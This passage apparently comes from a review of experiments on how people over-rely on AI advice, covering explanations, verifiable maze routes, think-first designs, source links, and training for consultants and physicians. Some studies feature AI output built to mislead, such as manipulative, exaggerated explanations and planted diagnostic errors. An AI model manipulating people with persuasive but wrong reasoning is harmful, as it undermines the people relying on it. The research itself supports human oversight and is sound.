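Marusich and colleagues preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but accounted for only about 3% of the variation. It had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44).

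People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The preregistered hypothesis concerned only how often they followed it overall. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Exploratory results are more likely than preregistered ones to be due to chance, so these need a new experiment to confirm them.

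The lack of an effect on accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow right and wrong predictions alike Δ more often. Because each question has only two answers, accuracy changes by

0.7Δ − 0.3Δ = 0.4Δ

If people followed the AI 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people in each condition could easily miss. They would also catch fewer of the AI's errors.

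The experiment is less informative about persuasion itself. The researchers acknowledge that the extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some people off. A company's AI adviser would be unlikely to write like that, and a measured argument might persuade more people. The participants were also members of the public with no special knowledge of incomes or schools, so they had little basis for questioning a plausible explanation.

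### Highlighted words and charts

An explanation can also point to evidence without making an argument. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested explanations of this kind in recruitment. In five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees, participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They checked 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Half of the applicants were suitable. All but a control group also saw the result of a supposed pre-screening, which was right for 75% of applicants.

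The first two experiments compared advice from "AI-Hire", a fictitious program, with the same advice from a human colleague, and the source made little difference. In the other three, some participants also saw explanations of the AI's advice. Two of these experiments used heatmaps, which shade the words the program treats as important, and the last used charts showing how fully an applicant met each criterion. The table gives the share of correct decisions in these three experiments. Its last two columns combine people who saw explanations with people who saw advice alone.

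| | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmaps, different time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by less than 2 percentage points in each experiment, and Cecil and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce overreliance. Participants followed between 37% and 39% of the wrong advice. People with no advice were right about 72% of the time, so someone who ignored the program would have agreed with its wrong advice in only about 28% of cases.

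In the experiment with charts, right advice raised accuracy by about 5 points compared with no advice, and wrong advice lowered it by about 9. Right advice was three times as common, so average accuracy still rose slightly. As with the claims clerk, people who received advice became more inclined to say yes, and neither kind of explanation corrected this.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was and how much they trusted it. On average they rated wrong advice lower, so they noticed some of the errors. But those who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed right advice rated theirs. An employer who asked staff whether the tool had helped would therefore get favourable answers even from those who had followed wrong advice.

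The heatmaps and charts seem to have been harmless compared with GPT-4's written reasons, which moved screeners towards rejecting good proposals. This might be because shading a word does not give an argument for a conclusion, but the tasks differed too much to be sure. Even an explanation that makes no difference takes up space on the screen and some of the reader's attention.

### Language models as readers

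Some companies turn the technical output of a forecasting program into prose so that managers can understand it. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether such prose is useful, with language models standing in for human readers. A program forecast one household's weekly electricity consumption, and a standard method calculated how much each input contributed to a forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 described these contributions in words, then made 2,730 judgments about the forecasts, some with the prose and some without.

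The prose did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks. In the first, the models chose which of four ranges each forecast's error fell in. They were right 41.7% of the time with the figures alone and 39.2% with the prose as well, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues report that the prose still made the models more confident overall, and that text with no useful content had the same effect. In another task, the researchers fed abnormal inputs to the forecasting program. Models that read its explanations were worse at flagging the resulting forecasts as unreliable.

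This is weak evidence about human readers. The models already had the figures that the prose described, but a manager who cannot interpret those figures might learn something from the prose. The first task may also have been too hard to show any benefit. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 fell in the same range of error, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the models were in any condition.

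The result is more directly relevant to companies that use one AI system to check another. If the checking system behaves like these models, it may do better with the forecast and the raw data but without the first system's reasons for its answer.

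## Designs that make checking easier or compulsory

Written reasons can make advice more persuasive without helping people check it. Other designs are meant to increase scrutiny directly, either by making a check so quick that people are willing to do it or by making people think before they see the advice. Experiments with both kinds show that acceptance and scrutiny can change independently.

### When people bother to check

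In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. People can accept an AI's advice with almost no effort, or they can engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. They weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of engaging against the benefit of getting the answer right.

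The paper sets out this cost-benefit account in words. A simple version in symbols is that a person checks when

(1 − p) × B > C − F

Here p is how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is right, B is what they gain by avoiding a wrong answer, C is the effort of checking, and F is the effort of following the advice unchecked. As in Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters, a check always finds any error.

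Persuading people that a system is accurate makes them check it less. Bonuses for right answers, clearer explanations and compulsory delays all make checking more attractive. An employer can therefore make a system more pleasant to use and also get more scrutiny by making its output easier to check, for example with clearer explanations.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why explanations so often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people judged whether a review was positive, which is so easy that an explanation saves no effort. In another, they answered law-school admission questions, and following the AI's argument may have been about as hard as answering the question.

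### Checking a maze

The researchers tested the account by asking people to solve mazes on a screen. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

Suppose the AI suggests exit C in a hard maze. If it gives no explanation, checking the answer takes as much work as solving the maze, because the person has to search 2,500 squares for a route. If the AI also draws its route in red, the person can follow the line and look for a place where it passes through a wall, which would show that the AI has made a mistake. In this experiment, the AI's wrong routes always passed through a wall. If the line reaches C without crossing one, the person knows that C is right without having to find a route or trust the AI.

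The AI could also describe the same route in words, such as "left, left, up, right, down." Checking these directions is about as tiring as solving the maze, because the person has to keep their place in the list and the maze at once, and one slip puts every later step in the wrong square.

When an AI gives its reasons in a paragraph, the reader often can't verify the conclusion by checking those reasons alone. For example, GPT-4 gave one of MIT Solve's screeners an argument that a proposal was not worth a reviewer's time. Every sentence in such an argument can be true and the conclusion still wrong, because the AI has left out something important. To find out, the screener has to judge the whole proposal again.

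### What reduced overreliance in the mazes

Four of the five studies measured how often people accepted a wrong exit.

| What the researchers varied | People | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with no explanation | 340 | Higher in medium mazes than in easy ones |
| Red path or no explanation | The same 340 | Lower with the path in hard mazes, no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
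| Red path or written directions | 340, half of them from the first study | Lower with the path in medium and hard mazes |
| How obvious the explanation made an error | 286, of whom 31 were new | Lowest when the error was most obvious |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

If the paper's estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze were nearly six times as high with no explanation as with the red path. Written directions were no better than no explanation.

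The large bonus gave people more financial reason to check the AI's answers. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of the mazes in that study, so checking could add at most a quarter of a cent per maze to a person's expected pay with the small bonus, but about 12 cents with the large one.

In the study of obvious errors, the red line either stopped when it hit a wall or turned blue beyond it. None of the people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them. A program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could also look for another route. The result shows that people reject advice when they can see it is wrong, but an AI system at work can rarely locate its own mistakes.

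The fifth study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They repeatedly chose between 100 credits with only the AI's answer and fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to estimate how much people would give up for the explanation. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more for the red path than for written directions. They also valued the path more in medium mazes than in easy ones. People preferred the explanation that made them less likely to accept errors, which suggests that one design can improve both acceptance and oversight.

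Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report how often people followed right advice, but in an exploratory analysis, the red path raised overall accuracy in hard mazes. People must therefore have gained more right answers by rejecting bad advice than they lost, if any, by doubting good advice.

Most AI explanations are harder to check than a red line. A heatmap, for example, shows what influenced a program's answer but not whether the answer is right. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some." Time pressure makes the problem worse. The paper cites a study of clinicians who had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and instead asked for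 evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Highlighting helped most in hard mazes, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that it helped most with easy decisions. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a program's prediction, and about half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it.

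The analysis covered 14 biographies that the program got wrong. To measure how hard each one was, the researchers also had participants classify biographies without AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people spread their answers evenly over the five professions.

For the easiest biographies, people who saw highlighting accepted wrong predictions less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies, people who saw highlighting accepted wrong predictions more often. According to the published estimates, the effect reversed at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people choose the same answer. The change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but few biographies scored above 0.5, and accuracy on those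 was almost the same with and without highlighting. The evidence that explanations harm the hardest decisions is therefore weak. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the biographies that the program got right, so the effect of highlighting on whether people accept correct predictions is unknown.

The two experiments are compatible because they define difficulty differently. A hard maze takes a long time to solve but has a clear answer, and the red line saves most of the work. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but seems to fit more than one profession. If a reader can already tell that someone is a professor, highlighting the word "patients" shows why the program wrongly chose physician. A reader who can't decide between surgeon and physician might take the same highlighting as a reason to agree with the program.

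Many decisions at work are hard in this second way. A doctor may look at an unclear scan for as long as a clear one and still be unsure. Zhang and colleagues suggest using explanations of this kind to help people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. For harder decisions, they suggest providing information that helps with the decision itself, such as relevant medical literature, or helping people compare several possibilities instead of recommending one.

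### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar measures could reduce overreliance on AI. In the cost-benefit account, such measures work by making it harder to follow advice without thinking.

The 199 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

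Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident it was. The researchers compared these arrangements with three designs meant to make people think first:

- people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it

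Each participant used two arrangements in turn and answered 12 scored questions in each. In each set of 12, the AI was wrong on three. The table combines the three think-first designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
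| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The think-first designs reduced overreliance on the AI from 64% to 48% for the choice of ingredient. For the full answer, which also included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still found the right ingredient much less often than people with no AI.

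Average accuracy hardly changed, because people also became less willing to follow right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention this in their discussion of the experiment, and the averages show roughly how large the loss was. If h is the share of people who found the ingredient when the AI was right, then for advice shown immediately

0.75h + 0.25 × 8% = 56%

so h is 72%. The same calculation gives 67% for the think-first designs. They therefore reduced reliance on right advice by about 5 percentage points and on wrong advice by 16. Over 100 questions, people gained about five right answers when the AI was wrong and lost about four when it was right. They became more reluctant to say yes, but they also became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

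### The ratings people gave

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. In this case, trying to strengthen oversight seems to reduce acceptance, so an employer who chose the system staff liked most would tend to reject the one that best protected against errors.

The evidence on whether think-first designs lower acceptance is mixed. People found them significantly more complex than designs that showed advice immediately. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.72 for the think-first designs and 3.91 for immediate advice, and willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 compared with 3.78, but neither difference was statistically significant.

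The conclusion rests more on correlations. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could arise even if the design didn't affect their opinions, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it whichever design they use.

The clearest sign of a conflict comes from people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy mental effort. The researchers divided participants into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half on this personality trait.

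| | Higher need for cognition: immediate advice | Higher: think-first | Lower need for cognition: immediate advice | Lower: think-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to use frequently (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

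The half of participants who more enjoy mental effort were significantly less likely to follow wrong advice when using the think-first designs, and they trusted and liked those designs significantly less. Overreliance also fell in the other half, but not by a statistically significant amount, and their ratings did not change significantly.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between people with a higher need for cognition and those with a lower one. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, but the higher group improved more at getting the whole answer right. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the lower group.

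The researchers suggest stricter measures for people who are less inclined to think hard, since these people did not seem to mind them. They also suggest interrupting users only in the few cases where an interruption is likely to improve the decision. Fewer interruptions would annoy people less, but the system would need a good way to predict those cases.

### Links to evidence

Many AI systems now include links for checking their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these links in an experiment with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

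Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources also made people more confident in their own answers and more satisfied with Theta's justification, so they seem to have improved both acceptance and oversight.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people also relied less on those answers. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, a little like noticing a wall in the maze.

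Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that people in that experiment clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, and suspect that the links helped mainly by looking credible. That could explain why people relied more on right answers, but not easily why they relied less on wrong ones. Some of those who clicked probably found the mistakes. Links would help less if they led to poor sources, and Kim and colleagues cite research that found AI search engines often give inaccurate ones.

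Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the AI's answer. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false and its level of certainty, and could click to reveal the two documents it had used. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the level of certainty, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research".

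With the evidence this easy to reach, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation detectably changed either rate.

Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence can prevent explanations from causing overreliance. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, or whether it made people reject correct advice more often. Choosing to do more research is also easier than overriding the AI, because it doesn't commit anyone to a different answer. The researchers added this option after people in pilot sessions focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

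Explanations did reduce one kind of checking. Of the people without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less often (r = −0.29). This links acceptance to less checking, but trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in reported use. The researchers measured trust at the end, so some people may have trusted the AI less because they had checked and found mistakes.

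Evidence can mislead people. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Warnings and added friction

A general warning is easier to provide than evidence, but it also tends to reduce reliance on correct advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two law-school reasoning questions and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three alternatives.

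| Change to the advice | Main result |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer encouraging people to verify it | Improved appropriate reliance on the law-school questions but not on the jars |
| Highlighting on words the model was uncertain about | Had the least effect on reliance and made people's opinions of the advice worse |
| Guidance that did not state the answer directly | Made people better at relying on themselves when they should, but took them significantly longer |

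Overall, these changes reduced overreliance, but they also tended to reduce reliance on correct advice. The exception was the disclaimer on the law-school questions, possibly because people could reread the question and test the AI's argument, whereas they could not count jellybeans hidden in a photograph. There were only two questions of each kind, so the difference may not hold for other tasks.

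Another problem with highlighting uncertain words, as Bo and colleagues explain, is that it shows the model's uncertainty about a word rather than its uncertainty about the meaning. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers still struggle to measure language models' uncertainty reliably. With poor measures, people would check the wrong parts of an answer.

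Compulsory checks can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies such designs to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust.

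### Long series of similar tasks

Many experiments on overreliance give people dozens of similar tasks in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that this repetition may itself make people careless. If so, the experiments could exaggerate how much people overrely on AI when they use it only occasionally.

To test this, they gave 47 people 50 biographies like those in the experiment on easy and hard decisions. The program made a mistake on one biography in every five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did five at a time with at least an hour between sessions.

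Overreliance generally rose as people worked through the biographies, by about 1.5 percentage points for each set of five. In the single session, the average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds for the first to about 10 for the last. This is what Zhang and colleagues expected if long series make people careless. But people in the short sessions did not overrely less than those in the single session, and one analysis found that they overrelied more. Overreliance fell slightly over time only among people who had short sessions and no explanations, and the groups were too small to draw a firm conclusion from that.

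The short sessions may have been a poor test because having so many of them annoyed participants. Zhang and colleagues also note that people may come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the tasks are arranged. They therefore leave open whether long experiments cause overreliance.

Even if long experiments cause it, their results would apply to jobs made up of many similar decisions in a row, such as checking claims or moderating content. Think-first designs also need longer tests for such jobs. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study used each design for only 13 questions, including one for practice. A clerk who had to enter a first answer a hundred times a day might start typing whatever came to mind just to see the AI's advice.

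## Consultants and doctors trained to use AI

Training is another way to prepare people to oversee AI. Employers also use it to raise acceptance, as Yalcinkaya and Bidwell recommend. Employers in the EU have a legal duty to support their staff's AI literacy. A course can teach people to use a system better, to recognise its mistakes, or both. Experiments so far suggest that teaching people to use AI is much easier than teaching them to catch its errors.

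### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and a group of academic researchers ran an experiment with 758 BCG consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The "jagged frontier" is the paper's term for the uneven abilities of AI, which may do one task very well and fail at another that seems no harder to a person.

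For 373 of the consultants, the researchers and BCG wrote a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. The chief executive of Kleding, a fictitious company, wanted to know whether to invest in its men's, women's or children's brand to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a memo. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the figures did. GPT-4 missed this when the researchers gave it the question and the files. Consultants could find the right answer by reading the interviews carefully or by getting GPT-4 to work through the problem.

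The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a 30-minute overview of how to use it. Good results counted towards their annual bonuses.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time (seconds) | 2,260 | 1,853 | 1,571 |
| Coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

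About 16 of every 100 consultants chose the wrong brand when they worked without AI, so most of these consultants were clearly capable of solving the case. Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse. About 29 of every 100 chose the wrong brand when they had only GPT-4, and about 40 did when they also had the overview. Because GPT-4's obvious answer was wrong, most of the additional mistakes probably came from overreliance on it.

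The 10-point gap between the two groups with GPT-4 is less certain. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested it in three ways and got p-values between 0.08 and 0.10, so the gap is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The published percentages imply a 95% confidence interval from about 22 points worse with the overview to 1 point better. The experiment makes it unlikely that the overview helped by more than about a point, but it does not prove that the overview did harm.

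The evidence for a difference in time is stronger. Consultants who had received the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those given GPT-4 without it (p = 0.02). They may have checked less, but the time includes writing the memo, so they may also have become quicker at getting usable text from GPT-4.

Other people would have found it hard to catch these mistakes by reading the memos. The graders rated the memos for coherence without knowing which brand was right. Among memos that recommended the wrong brand, those written with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those written without it. By these estimates, a wrong memo written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while a correct memo written without AI averaged just under 6. A manager who judged the memos by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong recommendation.

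### What the overview taught

The training covered errors as well as how to write good instructions for GPT-4, although Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it a "prompt engineering overview". It had three parts, according to BCG's own account of the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023).

1. Instructors told participants about the best ways to use GPT-4.
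2. They showed how to apply this advice to a sample task.
3. Participants tried it themselves, using GPT-4 on a practice case they had just solved without AI.

Consultants about to work on the Kleding case also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve business problems. They saw an example of it failing at reasoning, and the instructors cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such tasks.

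Candelon and colleagues suggest that training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This is plausible, but the figures above do not test it. A simpler explanation is that a general warning does not help people much in spotting a particular error. A consultant who knew that GPT-4 could reason badly still had to notice that it had done so here, while reading a fluent argument for the wrong brand. In informal conversations afterwards, many participants said they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing, as the medical students in Wuhan apparently did.

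BCG overstates the failure when it says that even people who had been warned "did not challenge" GPT-4's output. Six in ten of them recommended the right brand, so many must have challenged GPT-4's first answer or reached their own. BCG also says that trained consultants did "considerably worse" than untrained ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

Skill at the underlying task only partly protected consultants. Those who had solved the practice case correctly were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the Kleding case, and those in their first year at BCG were about 12 points less likely to. Candelon and colleagues report that even the consultants who had done best on the practice case performed 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it.

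Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) concludes that leaders should train people "to exercise judgment rather than outsource it". This aim is sensible, but the only course in this experiment included a warning against outsourcing judgment and had no detectable benefit on the task where judgment mattered.

### Training for tasks that suited GPT-4

The other 385 consultants did 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, all about a new shoe for a neglected market. They suggested ideas, divided customers into groups, wrote slogans and drafted a press release. Graders rated the work from 1 to 10.

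Consultants without AI averaged 4.38, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.68, and those who also received an overview averaged 5.86. The benefit of the overview was small but statistically significant in all four main analyses. When specialists in shoe design graded the same work, the benefit was similar in size and its statistical significance was borderline. The overview had no significant benefit in a separate test of how creative each shoe idea was.

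For these tasks, Candelon and colleagues found that each 10% increase in a final answer's divergence from GPT-4's draft was associated with a drop in quality of about 17 percentile points. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that relying heavily on GPT-4 worked well for the shoe task but badly for the Kleding case.

A course that made people follow GPT-4 more closely on every task would explain both results. This would be like the claims clerk's general shift towards yes. An employer who tested the course only on tasks that suited GPT-4 would consider it a success. However, the two sets of tasks are not exactly comparable, because different consultants did each set and BCG adapted the overview to the task that followed.

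The two results can't be added up to decide whether the course was worthwhile, because a gain of 0.18 points in the quality of a press release and a possible 10-point fall in correct recommendations are on different scales. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how often staff meet a task like the Kleding case and how much harm a bad recommendation does. Staff may not know which kind of task they have, which is the main problem that Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe.

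The experiment tested only one task of the kind that GPT-4 got wrong, using the version available in April 2023. A current model might well solve the Kleding case on the first attempt. The experiment is still relevant to tasks on which newer models make convincing mistakes, but its percentages are not a sound basis for predicting how often people will miss those mistakes.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

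The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. The other half were offered the same recommendations without the errors. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

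According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, identifying findings for or against each one, and choosing sensible next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
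|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss in the faulty cases was about twice as large as the averages show. The unadjusted averages then imply a score of about 62% for the top diagnosis when the advice was wrong. So physicians still did reasonably well in many of the faulty cases, though some physicians may never have looked at the advice.

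The trial shows that physicians could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points instead of 14, or only 5. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the physicians and then show both halves the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

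The trial also had no group without AI, which makes the loss harder to interpret. Qazi and colleagues attribute it to automation bias. The errors could mislead physicians who received faulty recommendations, but these physicians also lacked the correct advice that helped the others. Even a physician who recognised and ignored every error would have had less help in those three cases.

A companion trial suggests that missing out on good advice could account for much of the loss. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 trained physicians in Pakistan who used conventional resources, either alone or with a language model. They scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. Qazi and colleagues' trial used a similar scoring method, and the implied reasoning score in its faulty cases was about 62%. On the face of it, physicians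 with wrong advice did better than physicians with none. The comparison is very rough, because the companion trial's cases may have been harder. Even its physicians with a language model scored 13.5 points below those who received error-free advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. Like the recruiters who overruled a perfect AI, these physicians failed to make full use of good advice. The companion paper presents its results as evidence of a "critical need for AI education", but like the other trial, it did not test the effect of education. All its participants had taken a course, so the 27.5-point adjusted benefit is the effect of access to the model.

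### Operators who had seen the aid fail

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, researchers in Berlin, tested a different kind of training, in which the system gives some wrong diagnoses while people are learning to use it. Operators who encountered these errors later checked the system's diagnoses more thoroughly than operators who had only been told it might fail.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) describe that experiment and extend it to another kind of failure. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a computer aid sounded an alarm and then gave a diagnosis. The students could check both by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings.

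All the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand before they used the aid. The researchers then told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students, but for the others it gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had found.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only received the warning overlooked this fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. Experiencing this failure helped the warned students in a way the warning had not. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of them overlooked it for that long, compared with 18% of the other group.

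The benefit of learning to watch for missing alarms did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover each function of a system and the ways it can fail. The exact percentages are unreliable because the analysis included only 23 students, but the earlier experiment found the same pattern in reverse. Experience of wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more, but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms.

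*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with the same kind of simulation, in which 88 engineering students were all warned to check every diagnosis before confirming it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. The final error misled 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%).

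Students' trust in the aid fell after an early failure and then slowly recovered, which is especially relevant to employers who worry that showing people errors will put them off. At the end of the first half-hour, students who had met an early failure still rated the aid as much less trustworthy, although it had given five correct diagnoses since. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single failure. Checking did not fall as trust recovered. These students continued to look at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students whose aid had not yet failed, and they took no longer overall. Acceptance could therefore recover without overreliance returning, at least over a session of about two hours.

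Checking more did not always prevent errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings that would have exposed it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". An employer who recorded only whether staff opened the evidence would have counted these students as careful reviewers.

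*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review co-written by Manzey, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments fit this claim if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still followed wrong diagnoses. But the experiments suggest that the right training can make such errors much less common.

Two features of these experiments probably helped. The readings were enough to settle whether a diagnosis was right, like the red line through the maze, so more checking led directly to fewer mistakes. The students in the larger experiment had also passed a test of finding faults without the aid. Many employees work with less conclusive evidence, and some have never done the task alone. The experiments do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so they show better detection of errors but do not fully measure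 how well students told right diagnoses from wrong ones.

### Lessons in AI literacy

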